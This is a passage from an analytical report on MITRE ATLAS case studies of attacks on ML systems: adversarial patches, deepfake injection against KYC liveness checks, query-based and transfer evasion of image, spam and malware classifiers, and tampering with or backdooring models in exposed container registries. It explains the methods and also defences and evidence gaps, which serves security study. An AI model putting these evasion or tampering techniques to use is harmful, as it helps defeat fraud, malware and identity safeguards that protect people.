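With a printed object, the attacker controls the print, but the model receives a photograph of it. The printer shifts the colours, and the camera records the object at some distance, at some angle and in some light. Let *t* be one such combination of changes, so that the model receives *t*(*x′*), and let *D* be the range of combinations that the attacker expects, with their probabilities. The attacker now looks for the *x′* that maximises

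E over *t* ~ *D* of [log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*))],

where E means the average over *D*. The limit on visible change becomes an average as well, so that the expected difference between *t*(*x′*) and *t*(*x*) has to stay below ε. A patch can do without this limit, because the attacker restricts the change to a small area and accepts that people will see it.

The attacker can't compute the average over every possible photograph, so they estimate it from a random sample. In each round, they draw some random combinations of changes, work out the slopes for each, average them and adjust the pattern slightly. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at a time for their three-dimensional objects. For flat patches, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) also allows for the patch being partly covered or bent, both of which are likely if somebody wears it on their face.

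An invented patch with only two cells shows what the averaging does. Let *a* and *b* be the brightness of the cells, from 0 to 1, and let the model's score for the target person be

*s* = 4*a* − 2*b* − 1.5,

with *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The service names the target when *s* is above zero.

Close up, the best patch is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which scores 2.5. From further away, the camera blurs the two cells into one grey of 0.5. The score falls to 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the attack fails. If the attacker expects each distance half the time and maximises the average of log *P*, the best patch is *a* = 1 and *b* ≈ 0.65. It scores 1.2 close up and 0.15 from further away, so the attack works at both distances.

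If the attacker averaged the plain scores, the first patch would score higher, 1.0 to 0.675, because its large margin close up would outweigh its failure at a distance. Taking the logarithm changes the result because it gives little extra credit for a large margin and penalizes a miss heavily.

### How well the method works

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a standard image classifier. In simulation, they made 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested each under 1,000 random changes, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. The classifier returned the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times.

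| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time. The physical results are clearly worse than the simulated ones but still strong, and they include useful controls.

MITRE's team had a harder task than Athalye and colleagues, who optimised against the same model that they tested. MITRE's patch had to work both when photographed and when moved from the proxy to the real service. The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the range *D* that the attacker chose. Widening *D* generally requires a stronger pattern, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work.

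### What MITRE leaves out

MITRE reports that the team succeeded, but not how often or in how many attempts. If a patch works one time in ten, a team that tries it twenty times has an 88% chance of at least one success, so a report of success alone does not show whether the attack was reliable. It is also unclear whether the team succeeded more than once. The older *Case Studies Page* described "a targeted misclassification", while the last step of the current entry uses the plural.

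MITRE reports no control test showing how often the service confused the same two people without the patch, and it does not say how alike they looked. It also omits the size of the patch, where the team put it, and the distances and angles at which it worked.

MITRE also doesn't give the number of queries, so readers can't judge whether the vendor could have noticed them. The published steps include no test of the patch against the service before the final attempt, although the team had API access and could have submitted digital photos with the patch added. Either the team skipped this easy check or MITRE left it out of its account.

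The two versions of the case also differ on the final stage. On the *Case Studies Page*, the team used an exposed API and included the patch "in the input stream", with no mention of printing. The team may have sent camera footage to the API, or it may have pasted the patch into images digitally, in which case the exercise would show much less about cameras. The current entry is probably right, because it is more specific and MITRE calls the attack physical in both versions. But MITRE is the only source for this, since it both ran the exercise and publishes the catalogue.

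MITRE does not name the vendor or say whether the vendor agreed to the exercise, was told the result or changed anything. On the *Case Studies Page*, MITRE asked outside contributors for attacks on production, commercial systems and told them to practise responsible disclosure, which normally means informing the owner first. If MITRE followed its own rules, the target was a live product and the vendor knew. More than six years later, an outsider cannot tell whether the weakness remains.

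### iProov's video in place of the camera image

In November 2025 MITRE added a newer attack on a face check to ATLAS, as case AML.CS0033. The red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification, attacked the identity check in a mobile app for financial services. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges call this check "know your customer", or KYC. Its biometric part compares a live picture or short video of the customer with their identity document, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a study of face-swapping attacks on such checks.

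MITRE dates the exercise to 2024. The team collected a person's details and high-definition pictures of their face, then registered an account in that person's name. It obtained three ready-made tools: a program that swaps faces in video in real time, broadcasting software, and an Android app that replaces the phone's camera image with a video stream. When the financial app required a live face, the team sent it the face-swapped video. The app accepted the video, which gave the team an authenticated account under a false identity.

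Such apps also test liveness, or whether a real person is in front of the camera. A passive test analyses the picture, while an active one asks the user to do something, such as turn their head. iProov's video passed both kinds. In its announcement, iProov (2025) said that deepfakes can now imitate the movements that active tests look for. With a real-time swap, the attacker can follow the instructions in person, and the false face moves with the real one.

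iProov has a product to sell, and it described the ATLAS entry as "independent, third-party validation". That is too strong. The entry has no references, and nothing in it suggests that MITRE repeated the test. According to Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, the team bypassed the liveness checks in a test environment. MITRE writes that the team logged in under a victim's identity, but iProov says that the head of its red team, Panos Papadopoulos, used a fictitious one. Neither names the app or gives a success rate, so this case has much the same gaps as MITRE's own. It is decent evidence that the method can work and no evidence of how many apps it would defeat.

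### What replaced the patch

In a remote check, the attacker owns the phone, which removes most of the difficulty that expectation over transformation was meant to solve. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, the attacker replaces the live feed in software and bypasses the physical camera. No printer shifts the colours and no unknown angle or light affects the image, so the attacker is again in the position of someone sending an image file to an API.

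The attack on the model has changed as well. MITRE's patch exploited a quirk in how a model processes faces, which the team needed a proxy model to find. A face swap needs no proxy model, gradients or list of identities, because the attacker chooses the victim in advance and the fake face is meant to look like the victim to anyone. The face matcher correctly matches the face to the victim, and the error is accepting the video as live. ATLAS still classifies this under Evade AI Model, whose definition includes deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data.

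The evasion also came at a different point in each operation. MITRE's team logged in first, and the evasion was the final result. iProov's team had no existing account to use and got in by fooling the face check, so MITRE places that evasion under Initial Access.

Cost and scale probably matter more to criminals than any of this. iProov (2023) argued in a slide presentation that an attacker can show a camera only one fake at a time, while video injection can be highly automated. It reported that injection attacks on the web were five times as common as attacks shown to the camera. That is a vendor's own figure, but the argument about scale is sound, because someone has to stand in front of a camera with every printed patch.

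The patch was a researchers' attack from the start. MITRE grades both Physical Countermeasures and Physical Environment Access as Demonstrated rather than Realized, so ATLAS has no record of a real attacker using either. Two fraudsters in China, by contrast, began a scheme in 2018 that used a virtual camera against a tax office's face check. A patch still makes sense against a camera that the operator owns, such as one at the door of a building, because the attacker cannot replace the feed without breaking into the system behind it. However, a guard at that door might well notice a printed pattern on someone's face.

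The two attacks require different defences. A vendor can make a face model harder to fool with patches by, for example, training it on them. A better face matcher would not stop iProov's attack, because it would only recognise the false face more reliably. To stop that attack, the app has to establish that the video came from the phone's own camera. Checking whether the phone was rooted, meaning that its owner had removed the maker's restrictions, would not have been enough, because iProov's virtual camera app ran on ordinary phones. In 2023 iProov could cite an international standard for testing attacks shown to the camera, ISO/IEC 30107, but none for injected video. By late 2025 it was urging organisations to choose vendors tested against a new European standard for injection attacks, CEN 18099.

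## Three evasion exercises without an intrusion: an image model, an email filter and a malware detector

MITRE's team had at least a login to the face identification service. In three other ATLAS exercises, the teams took no files from the target and, as far as the records show, used no account that an ordinary user wouldn't have. They learned about the models from a published model, the headers of returned emails and software on the user's own computer. These are not combined exercises, because they include no intrusion, but they show how far an attacker can get when the owner has properly secured every account and storage folder.

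### Microsoft's edge product

In February 2020 the Azure Red Team, which also took part in the Azure exercise, attacked an image model in a new Microsoft product. The product was for running AI "at the edge", on devices close to the source of the data, such as cameras or factory machines, instead of in a data centre. The MITRE ATLAS entry for the exercise, AML.CS0011, lists five steps and no references.

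The team researched the model and found that its base model, the general model that a company adapts to its own product, was publicly available. The team obtained this base model, sent it queries and studied the answers. It then built an automated system that kept altering one image, in ways a person could not see, until the base model misclassified it. When the team gave the altered image to the product, the product misclassified it too.

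The public model served the same purpose as the replica in the Azure exercise, but the team did not have to build it or read any private data. According to MITRE's early *Case Studies Page*, reconnaissance was the only step from ATT&CK.

MITRE classifies the search as black-box optimisation, which is odd because a team that had downloaded the base model could have read its weights and used the faster white-box method. The public version may have been available only as an online service, or the team may have preferred a search that needs only inputs and outputs, because the same program then works on any model.

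### How an automated query loop works

In the formal version of the task in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attacker starts from an image *x*₀ that the model labels correctly as *y* and has at most *n* queries to find an evasion example within the limit on changes. If the model returns a score *f*ₖ(*x*) for every label *k*, the attacker can follow progress through the margin

*m*(*x*) = *f*ᵧ(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *y* of *f*ₖ(*x*),

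which is the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

The simplest loop changes the image slightly at random, stays within the limit and queries the model. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it. The loop repeats until the margin is negative or the budget runs out. Many query-based attacks use a rule of this type, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

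Suppose a model gives a picture 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", a margin of 0.50. If one random change in four helps, and each helpful change lowers the margin by 0.02, the loop needs 26 helpful changes and about 104 queries. Measuring the slope for every pixel value separately would take far longer, because a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and one round would need 150,529 queries. More efficient loops choose their random changes better. One of them, Square Attack, alters square patches of the image and often succeeds within a few dozen queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

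The loop is much slower if the model returns only a label, because the attacker can't tell a helpful change from a useless one until the label flips. Attackers therefore often start with an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original, checking that the label stays wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* puts the number of queries for a label-only attack in the thousands, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts it at up to tens of thousands.

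Pearce and Severi warn in their conference slides, *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, that saving the finished image as a JPEG can ruin it, because the compression changes the pixels that the loop adjusted.

MITRE does not say whether Microsoft's team saw scores or only labels, or how many queries it made. The query count matters less than usual here, because the loop seems to have run on the public model, and the team needed to send the product only the finished image. But this makes it a transfer attack, which can fail if the company has changed the base model enough. The attack worked at least once, but MITRE does not report its success rate, how much Microsoft had adapted the model, or any fix.

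### Proofpoint's email filter

Nick Landers and Will Pearce attacked a spam filter in 2019, when both worked at the consultancy Silent Break Security. Pearce later joined Microsoft. They released their code with *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019), a talk on machine learning for red teams at the DerbyCon conference on 7 September. MITRE lists the attack as an exercise (case AML.CS0008), although nothing in the entry shows that the vendor had agreed to it.

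The target was Proofpoint Email Protection, which checks a company's mail for spam. The filter wrote its model's scores into the headers, the technical lines that email programs normally hide. Outsiders can't usually read the headers of mail delivered to somebody else, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how they could get scores for emails they sent. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, and the customer had not set the filter to reject such mail, a mail server behind the filter would send back a "bounce" message with the scores still in it.

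In *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, an episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast, Pearce described how they used this. They sent every email in a large public collection from the energy company Enron through the filter and recorded the scores. This gave them a training set of emails labelled with the filter's scores.

The headers contained several scores. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the spam and phishing scores. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They trained a neural network to predict this score from a "bag of words", which records the words in an email and ignores their order.

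They then searched the copy for words that changed the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among those that improved it, and "software", "99" and "unsub" were among those that worsened it. A spammer would probably not guess that "tyson" helps. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

The copy must have been rough, since a bag of words contains nothing about the sender or the layout of the message. The *Case Studies Page* groups it with replicas that are generally less faithful than the original. The researchers did not need an accurate copy, because they only had to know roughly which words helped an email get past the filter.

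It is less certain how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox. MITRE says that the researchers bypassed the system, but gives no success rate. Proofpoint replied that mlxlogscore was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Scores collected from non-existent addresses would reveal little about that engine. Proofpoint was defending its own product, but its arguments are specific, and the researchers' published result concerns the score. There is good evidence that they raised the score, but much weaker evidence that they could reliably deliver spam.

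Proofpoint advised customers to turn on recipient verification, which stops mail to non-existent addresses before it can bounce, and said they could also remove the score header without making the filter less effective. It did not announce any change to the model.

### Why the filter received a vulnerability number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known flaw in a product a number, so that vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), in the US government's vulnerability database, gives this flaw's publication date as 30 March 2020. It describes the flaw as being able to build a copy of the model from the scores and use it to write emails that score well. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, assigned the number itself, according to its official record, *CVE-2019-20634*.

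Neither record gives a reason, but the rules left MITRE plenty of room. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, quote the three main ones:

- If the product's owner considers an issue a vulnerability, the body assigning numbers must do so too.
- If that body finds that an issue violates the product's security policy, it should treat it as a vulnerability.
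- If it receives a report of a new vulnerability with a negative impact, it may treat it as one.

The third rule is enough for Proofpoint's filter, since a spam filter that leaks information outsiders can use to get past it has an obvious negative impact. The case also looked like an ordinary software flaw because it involved a named product with an owner and was caused by a specific leak, which customers could close by changing a setting.

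Spring and colleagues describe a case that lacked these features. Their organisation, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. The warning had no CVE number, although the rules seemed to call for one. Several of the centre's analysts preferred to treat the problem as a general type of weakness, because nobody owns gradient descent or knows how to fix it.

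The rules also explain why some exercises lead to no entry in the CVE list. They forbid CVE numbers for products that the public can neither license nor obtain, which would exclude Microsoft's internal Azure service. They also forbid numbers for flaws that a developer finds and fixes before release without making them public. This may apply to the edge product, which was new when the red team attacked it.

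The CVE number did not settle the flaw's severity or type. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it 3.7 out of 10 (low) on version 3 of the usual severity scale and 4.3 (medium) on version 2. Proofpoint also calculated 3.7, counting slight harm to confidentiality and none to integrity, so the score covers the leaked numbers but not the emails that get past the filter. Adding a low impact on integrity would raise it to 4.8 (medium).

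Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent problem on the same scale and got 10.0, the maximum, because in the worst case the fooled model might be driving a car. Both attacks make a classifier err, but they received nearly opposite scores, mainly because of what each model controls.

NIST filed the Proofpoint flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a class of programming mistake. By the time of Spring and colleagues' paper, MITRE's list of weakness types already included a type for systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. A security team searching by weakness type for attacks on machine learning would probably miss the Proofpoint flaw.

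### Kaspersky's malware detector

An antivirus company has to check files on its customers' computers for malware, but uploading every file would use too much bandwidth and run into legal limits on taking data from a user's machine. In the product that Kaspersky's researchers studied, a program on the customer's computer therefore extracts features from each file and sends only those to a model in the cloud, which returns a verdict.

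Kaspersky published the experiment in *How to Confuse Antimalware Neural Networks* (2021), and MITRE lists it as case AML.CS0014. In what the company calls a gray-box setting, the attacker can't see the model but can study the feature extractor and get a verdict on any file by scanning it.

MITRE says that the team attacked one of Kaspersky's own antimalware models. The company's article is less clear, because it announces an attack on the product's models but gives evasion rates only for a "simple but well-functioning neural network" that the researchers built to be similar to the product model. They trained it on about 300 million Windows programs, half of them malicious. They set it to raise a false alarm on only one clean file in 100,000, where it detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

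#### Changing a file without breaking it

To keep the altered malware running, the researchers only added new sections, which are blocks of data inside the program file, and did not change the existing ones. Adding sections usually does not affect how a program runs. Under the earlier definition, *S*(*x*) contains the original file with extra material.

The text strings inside the file also restricted the search. The detector stores them in a Bloom filter, a fixed row of bits that all start at 0. For each string, a set of formulas picks a few positions and sets them to 1. An attacker can easily set more bits to 1 by adding strings, but resetting a bit to 0 would mean removing a string that the program may need. The search could therefore only change these bits from 0 to 1.

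Within these limits, the researchers first followed the slopes of the model's score with full access to the network, as in the white-box method described earlier.

| What the attacker changed | Detections removed |
|---|---|
| Strings and section data together | about 89% |
| Strings only | 80% |
| Section data only | about 73% |
| One ready-made section for every file | 17% |
| Several ready-made sections, from groups of similar attacks | 25–30% |

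The network had detected only about 60 of every 100 malicious files before the attacks, so the strongest attack would leave it detecting about 7. The last two rows are better news for the defender, because they mean that an attacker can't find one block of data that makes most malware look clean and has to run the search for each file. A computer can do this automatically, but the attacker has no universal block to pass on to other criminals.

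Strings naming functions that display windows and menus made a file look clean, while strings naming functions that download files made it look malicious. Kaspersky's lead data scientist, Alexey Antonov, described the attack as gluing pieces of data to a malicious file until the model stops recognising it.

The article reports no test of whether the altered programs still ran. The published algorithm changes the list of features, and the researchers simplified the Bloom filter by setting one bit where a real string would set several, which they said made almost no difference. The rates are therefore good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about finished malware.

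#### The attack without the model

For the gray-box test, the researchers collected malware and clean files that the original network had not seen in training. They extracted the files' features, which an outsider could do by taking the antivirus program apart. They then labelled the files twice, once with the full antivirus product and once with only the original network's verdicts. They trained several proxy models on this data, ran the search on the proxies and tested the results on the original network.

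The gray-box attack did about as well as the white-box one, and sometimes better, although it needed more steps. The researchers knew the design of the original network and made the proxies by changing the number and size of its layers. An outsider would have to guess the design, so the real gap between the two attacks may be wider.

#### The defences tested

The researchers examined four published types of defence. The first was distillation, which means training a second model on the scores of the first, but the attack easily fooled the second model too. The researchers also added random sections and random string bits to the training files to get the network used to extra material, but this did not help either.

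The third defence had some effect. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, normally only during training. The researchers left it on and scored each file several times. Scores varied more for altered files than for the originals, which let the researchers catch 50% of the altered files while wrongly flagging about 10% of the originals. The originals were malware, so the test did not measure how many clean files the method would flag. A 10% rate for clean files would be 10,000 times the false-alarm rate that Kaspersky accepts.

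The fourth was a monotonic network, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If *x′* is at least as large as *x* in every feature, then *s*(*x′*) ≥ *s*(*x*), where a high score means malware. Adding strings or sections could not lower a file's score, so this attack would fail. Kaspersky gives no detection rate for such a network. One drawback is that no feature could count as evidence that a file is clean. The network also would not stop an attacker who found a way to hide or remove suspicious strings.

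Kaspersky does not report adopting any of the four. It argues that its product is safe because fooling one network would not by itself get malware through. Other models monitor programs as they run, fixed rules add further checks, and human analysts examine the difficult cases. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers measured evasion against the network alone.

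### Three substitutes for stolen files

| Target | Substitute for theft | What it gave the attacker | What the attacker still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's edge product | Public base model | A close relative of the model | The changes that Microsoft had made |
| Proofpoint's filter | Scores in email headers | Labels for training a copy | The model's design and inputs |
| Kaspersky's detector | Feature extractor on the user's machine | The model's exact inputs | The model's design and weights |

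The base model was the most convenient substitute because the attacker could start searching at once, while the other two teams had to train their substitutes first. Landers and Pearce had detailed scores but had to guess which features of an email mattered. Kaspersky's researchers knew the features exactly but got only verdicts from the product, though they could collect as many as they liked by scanning files.

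Only Kaspersky's experiment measured what full access would have added. It would have added very little, apart from saving some steps that the attacker would run on their own computer. A stolen model file would probably have helped more against Proofpoint, where the copy was cruder.

The preparation was also easier to notice in some exercises than in others. Microsoft would have seen nothing while the team worked on a public model. Kaspersky would have seen scans, which are the normal use of its product. Proofpoint's customers had the best chance of noticing, because they were receiving a large volume of old Enron emails, and those that bounced had been sent to nonexistent recipients.

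Anderson's main recommendation after the Azure exercise, tighter permissions, would not have prevented any of these attacks. Proofpoint's customers could stop the leak by changing a setting. Kaspersky could hide its extractor only by collecting its customers' files, which it had avoided for legal and practical reasons. Microsoft could not withdraw a model that other people had already downloaded, although it could train its own version to differ more from the original. Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy of its filter might soon be wrong about some words, but a base model stays useful to an attacker as long as the product is built on it.

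## Trend Micro's exercise on AI models in exposed container registries

Two researchers at the security vendor Trend Micro, Alfredo de Oliveira and David Fiser, found 1,453 AI models that anyone on the internet could download without a password. Landers and Pearce, by contrast, had to train a copy of Proofpoint's model because they could not get the original. Most of the servers that de Oliveira and Fiser surveyed also seemed to accept uploads, so an intruder could have replaced a model with an altered one. MITRE lists their work as ATLAS case AML.CS0028, "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack". The entry covers both the survey of real servers and an attack that the researchers tried only in a mock-up.

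### Why companies keep models in container registries

A container registry is a server that stores container images. Developers build an image and upload ("push") it under a name and a tag, which usually marks the version. The machines that run the application then download ("pull") it. At many companies, an automated pipeline pulls whatever image currently has the right name and tag.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) describes an image as the file system of the future container, with everything the application depends on. This suits machine learning because a model file needs software that can load it, and the wrong version of that software may fail or give different results. Packaging both in one image lets the model run the same way on every machine. But anyone who can pull the image also gets the model, and sometimes credentials too. Dahlmanns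 and colleagues found private keys or API secrets in 8.5% of the 337,171 images they examined.

Companies can rent a registry from a cloud provider or run their own. In *Exposed Container Registries*, de Oliveira and Fiser (2023) write that self-run registries are more prone to mistakes. Dahlmanns and colleagues point out that, by default, a self-run registry lets anyone write to it unless the operator restricts this. Even a good company policy may not prevent exposure. According to eSecurity Planet's *Misconfigured Registries*, researchers found two open registries at a Fortune 100 technology company. The company traced the exposure to a developer who had set up a side project against the rules.

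### The survey

Trend Micro published its first survey on 26 September 2023. The researchers had downloaded 20,503 images, 9.31 terabytes in all, from 197 open registries on cloud platforms. For the second survey, published on 4 December 2024, they scanned every public IPv4 address, the older and still very common type of internet address. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Silent Sabotage*, report these results:

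| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registries open to anyone without a login | 8,817 |
| Open registries that seemed to accept uploads | 6,259 (71%) |
| Registries whose contents they analysed | 3,579 |
| AI-related images they found | 480 |
| Different AI models in those images | 1,453 |

Almost half of the models were in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which lets developers move models between machine-learning frameworks. Trend Micro repeated the figure of 1,453 when it announced the ATLAS case in 2025.

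The researchers sent each registry different types of web request and judged from the responses whether it would accept an upload, without uploading anything. This is less certain than trying an upload, but an independent researcher they cite tried to upload harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded on 3,719, or 81%. The 71% is therefore unlikely to be much too high.

The number of open registries is less certain. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 8,076 on 1 August 2022 but only 5,656 five days later. The difference came from registries on Amazon's cloud that all held the same single image. They suspected that another research project had set these up, perhaps as decoys for attackers. Oliveira and Fiser do not mention checking for decoys.

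Trend Micro's statement that the number of exposed registries had doubled since 2023 is also open to doubt, because Dahlmanns and colleagues had already found nearly as many in 2022 as Trend Micro found after the reported doubling. Oliveira and Fiser report that the number of AI images rose from none in 2023 to 480 a year later. Some of that rise is probably real, but the second survey analysed eighteen times as many registries as the first downloaded from.

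An intruder could do harm by altering a model only if a live system later pulled it. The survey did not measure whether live systems were pulling the models, and some of the registries may have been abandoned tests. The best sign that others mattered is that a few belonged to companies selling surveillance systems to cities and held images for face recognition and traffic inspection. Oliveira and Fiser write that they found these weaknesses before any attacker used them, but they do not explain how they could tell, since an altered model looks like any other file without the original for comparison.

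Trend Micro sells cloud security software and advertises it alongside the findings in its announcement. The company's commercial interest shows more in how it describes the attack than in its counts, which roughly match those from the independent scans.

### What was real and what was simulated

In the announcement, Trend Micro calls the case "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", but the researchers' article does not support this. Data poisoning corrupts training data, which the researchers did not touch, and the model they altered was in a mock-up they controlled.

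The MITRE ATLAS entry has nine steps. The wording changes partway through, from what the researchers did to what an adversary could do.

| Step | Content | ATLAS tactic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find over 8,000 exposed registries | Reconnaissance | Done |
| 2 | Pull over 20,000 images without logging in | Initial Access | Done |
| 3 | Find 1,453 models in the images | Discovery | Done |
| 4 | Gain full access to the models | AI Model Access | Done |
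| 5 | Keep the models as stolen intellectual property | Impact | Possible consequence |
| 6 | Alter a model's weights | Persistence | Worded as possible |
| 7 | Alter a model's architecture | Persistence | Worded as possible |
| 8 | Push the altered image under the original name and tag | Initial Access | Worded as possible |
| 9 | The deployed model misclassifies inputs | Impact | Worded as possible |

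Even the completed steps combine two surveys rather than describing one operation. The 20,000 images in step 2 come from the 2023 survey, in which the researchers found no AI images. The models in step 3 come from the 2024 survey. MITRE dates the whole case to 26 September 2023, more than fourteen months before the researchers published their count of models.

MITRE labels the case an exercise, but neither article shows that the owners had agreed to let anyone download their images. In the mock-up, which needed nobody's consent, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already found an open registry, much as a red team starts from an assumed breach. The attacker pulls the target image, extracts the ONNX model, studies its structure and chooses which weights or layers to change. The attacker then alters the model slightly so that it seems to work normally but errs in key situations, packs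 it back into the image and pushes the image to the registry.

The pushed image takes over the original's name and tag, so people and automated pipelines may pull it instead, as MITRE D3FEND's *Container Registry* explains. The intruder does not have to break into the production system, because the company's own pipeline installs the altered model there.

Besides changing weights or adding and removing layers, Oliveira and Fiser describe altering how a model prepares its inputs or presents its outputs. They also describe misusing pruning, which normally shrinks a network by removing parts that contribute little. An attacker could instead remove the parts that recognise one category, such as one type of fraud.

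The simulation ends when the researchers push the altered image to the registry. They do not report deploying it, and they do not say which model they changed or how often it was wrong afterwards. The simulation does not show whether a change useful to an attacker would get past an owner's tests.

### Changing the model instead of the input

In an evasion attack, the model *f* stays the same and the attacker looks for an input *x′* in *S*(*x*) with *f*(*x′*) in *T*. Someone who can write to the model file can leave the input alone and look for a new model *f′* such that

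*f′*(*x*) ∈ *T* for the inputs *x* that matter to the attacker, and

*f′*(*z*) = *f*(*z*) for nearly all the inputs *z* that the owner will test.

The limit on changes to the input disappears, and the owner's tests become the limit on changes to the model.

The payment service from the earlier example scored payments as 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₄ − 0.5 and blocked the payment (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), which scored 1.1. To evade it, the attacker had to change all four features by 0.15. An intruder with write access could instead change only the weight on the payer's history with the recipient (*x*₄), from −2 to −5. The original payment would then score 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.5 − 2.0 − 0.5 = −0.1 and go through.

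Because *x*₄ is never negative, this change can only lower scores. The service will not block any payment it would have allowed before, so the change gives honest customers no reason to complain. A test on known fraud would reveal the change only if it included enough fraudulent payments between people with some history. A fraudster can build up that history with a few small payments.

The intruder could make the error rarer by adding a layer that acts only on a certain pattern, which puts a backdoor in the model. If one payment in 100,000 fits the pattern, a test on 10,000 payments has only about a 10% chance of including any, and a single wrong answer would barely lower the measured accuracy. But the intruder then has to send payments that fit the pattern, which is some of the work an evasion attack requires, though there is no need to search for inputs that fool the model.

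A broader change to the model affects ordinary inputs, so the attacker needs to do nothing further, but the more inputs it affects, the sooner somebody is likely to notice. Oliveira and Fiser imagine a city whose tampered traffic system fines drivers for using phones they never touched. So many drivers would complain that the city would soon investigate.

In the Azure exercise, Microsoft's team crafted inputs for the model and did not alter it. Evasion usually has the advantage of needing only read access, but that advantage disappears in most of the open registries, which seemed to let strangers write as well. ATLAS lists the last step of both Microsoft's and Trend Micro's exercises under Evade AI Model, so a search for that technique returns attacks that use crafted inputs and attacks that alter the model.

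Tampering with a company's registry still takes more effort than the usual abuse of container images. Gadhave (2026), in *How Public Container Registries Have Become a Silent Risk Multiplier*, names cryptomining, the use of other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency, as the most common malicious use of public images. Cryptomining earns money on almost any machine, but an attacker can profit from an altered model only by knowing what it decides and how to exploit those decisions. Intruders have attacked AI systems left open without a login, such as exposed Ray clusters, so this way of getting in is realistic.

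### What a defender could find

| Evidence | Evasion, as in the Azure exercise | Tampering, as in AML.CS0028 |
|---|---|---|
| Access records | A login and unusual reads from storage | Pulls and a push, possibly with no account attached |
| Files | Nothing altered | An altered image in the registry and in every container started from it |
| Inputs | Unusual requests, if the service logs them | Ordinary ones, unless the attacker added a backdoor |
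| Errors | Only on the attacker's inputs | On any input that the change affects |

The altered file is the strongest evidence, but the owner needs a trusted copy to compare it with. The registry's log would show the push if the operator had enabled logging, but Oliveira and Fiser list missing audit logs among the common misconfigurations. If the registry requires no login, the log can show only the network address the image came from.

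Tampering is also easier to recover from than theft. An owner who notices a tampered model can restore the original image and end the errors that day, but the intruder keeps the copy they pulled and can still use it for evasion.

### Which defences would also stop theft

| Defence | Stops theft of the model | Stops tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Login required to read and write | Yes | Yes |
| Login required only to write | No | Yes |
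| Signed images, checked before deployment | No | Yes |
| Signature or checksum on the model file | No | Yes, if the system checks it before loading the model |
| Model stored outside the image, in a protected store | Yes | Yes, unless altered software loads a different model |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | No | No, but it may reveal the errors |

Requiring a login for both reading and writing is the simplest defence and the only one in the table that directly closes the opening in the survey. It fails if the password leaks. Underhill (2025), in *Flare Finds 10,000 Docker Hub Images Exposing Sensitive Secrets*, reports that more than 10,000 images on the largest public registry contained credentials, including secrets for the automated pipelines that build and deploy software. A login can also fail if the registry software has a flaw. NoScope, which found such a flaw in Gitea, a code-hosting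 program with its own registry, reports that the login service in affected versions gave a valid access token to visitors who presented no credentials. Anyone could then list and pull private images, including models, even though the login page worked.

In image signing, the developer signs each image with a private key stored away from the registry. KodeKloud's *The Hidden Risks in Public Container Registries and How to Mitigate Them* recommends combining signatures with an admission controller, software that checks an image before it can run. An intruder could still push an altered image but could not sign it without the key, so the controller would reject it. Signatures offer no protection if nobody checks them, and they don't prevent theft, because a signed image is as easy to download as an unsigned one.

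Checks on the model file work the same way at a smaller scale. Oliveira and Fiser consider the lack of any built-in check of integrity or origin the most significant security problem they found in ONNX, and they recommend signatures or checksums. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so altering even one weight changes it. The owner has to keep the correct checksum outside the image, or the intruder can replace it along with the model.

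Storing the model outside the image would have stopped the theft even with the registry open, as long as the image didn't contain the password for the model store. Encrypting images at rest, which Oliveira and Fiser also recommend, would have done little here because the registry was open to everyone.

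## Exercises against generative AI services

In the exercises so far, the target model returned a label, a score or a placement. Generative AI produces new content, and its best-known form, the large language model, generates text in response to text. Companies now build these models into cloud products that search a customer's files, draft emails or run code. A few sentences of ordinary English can be enough to attack these products, so an attacker may not have to search for a numerical weakness.

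### Text that acts as an instruction

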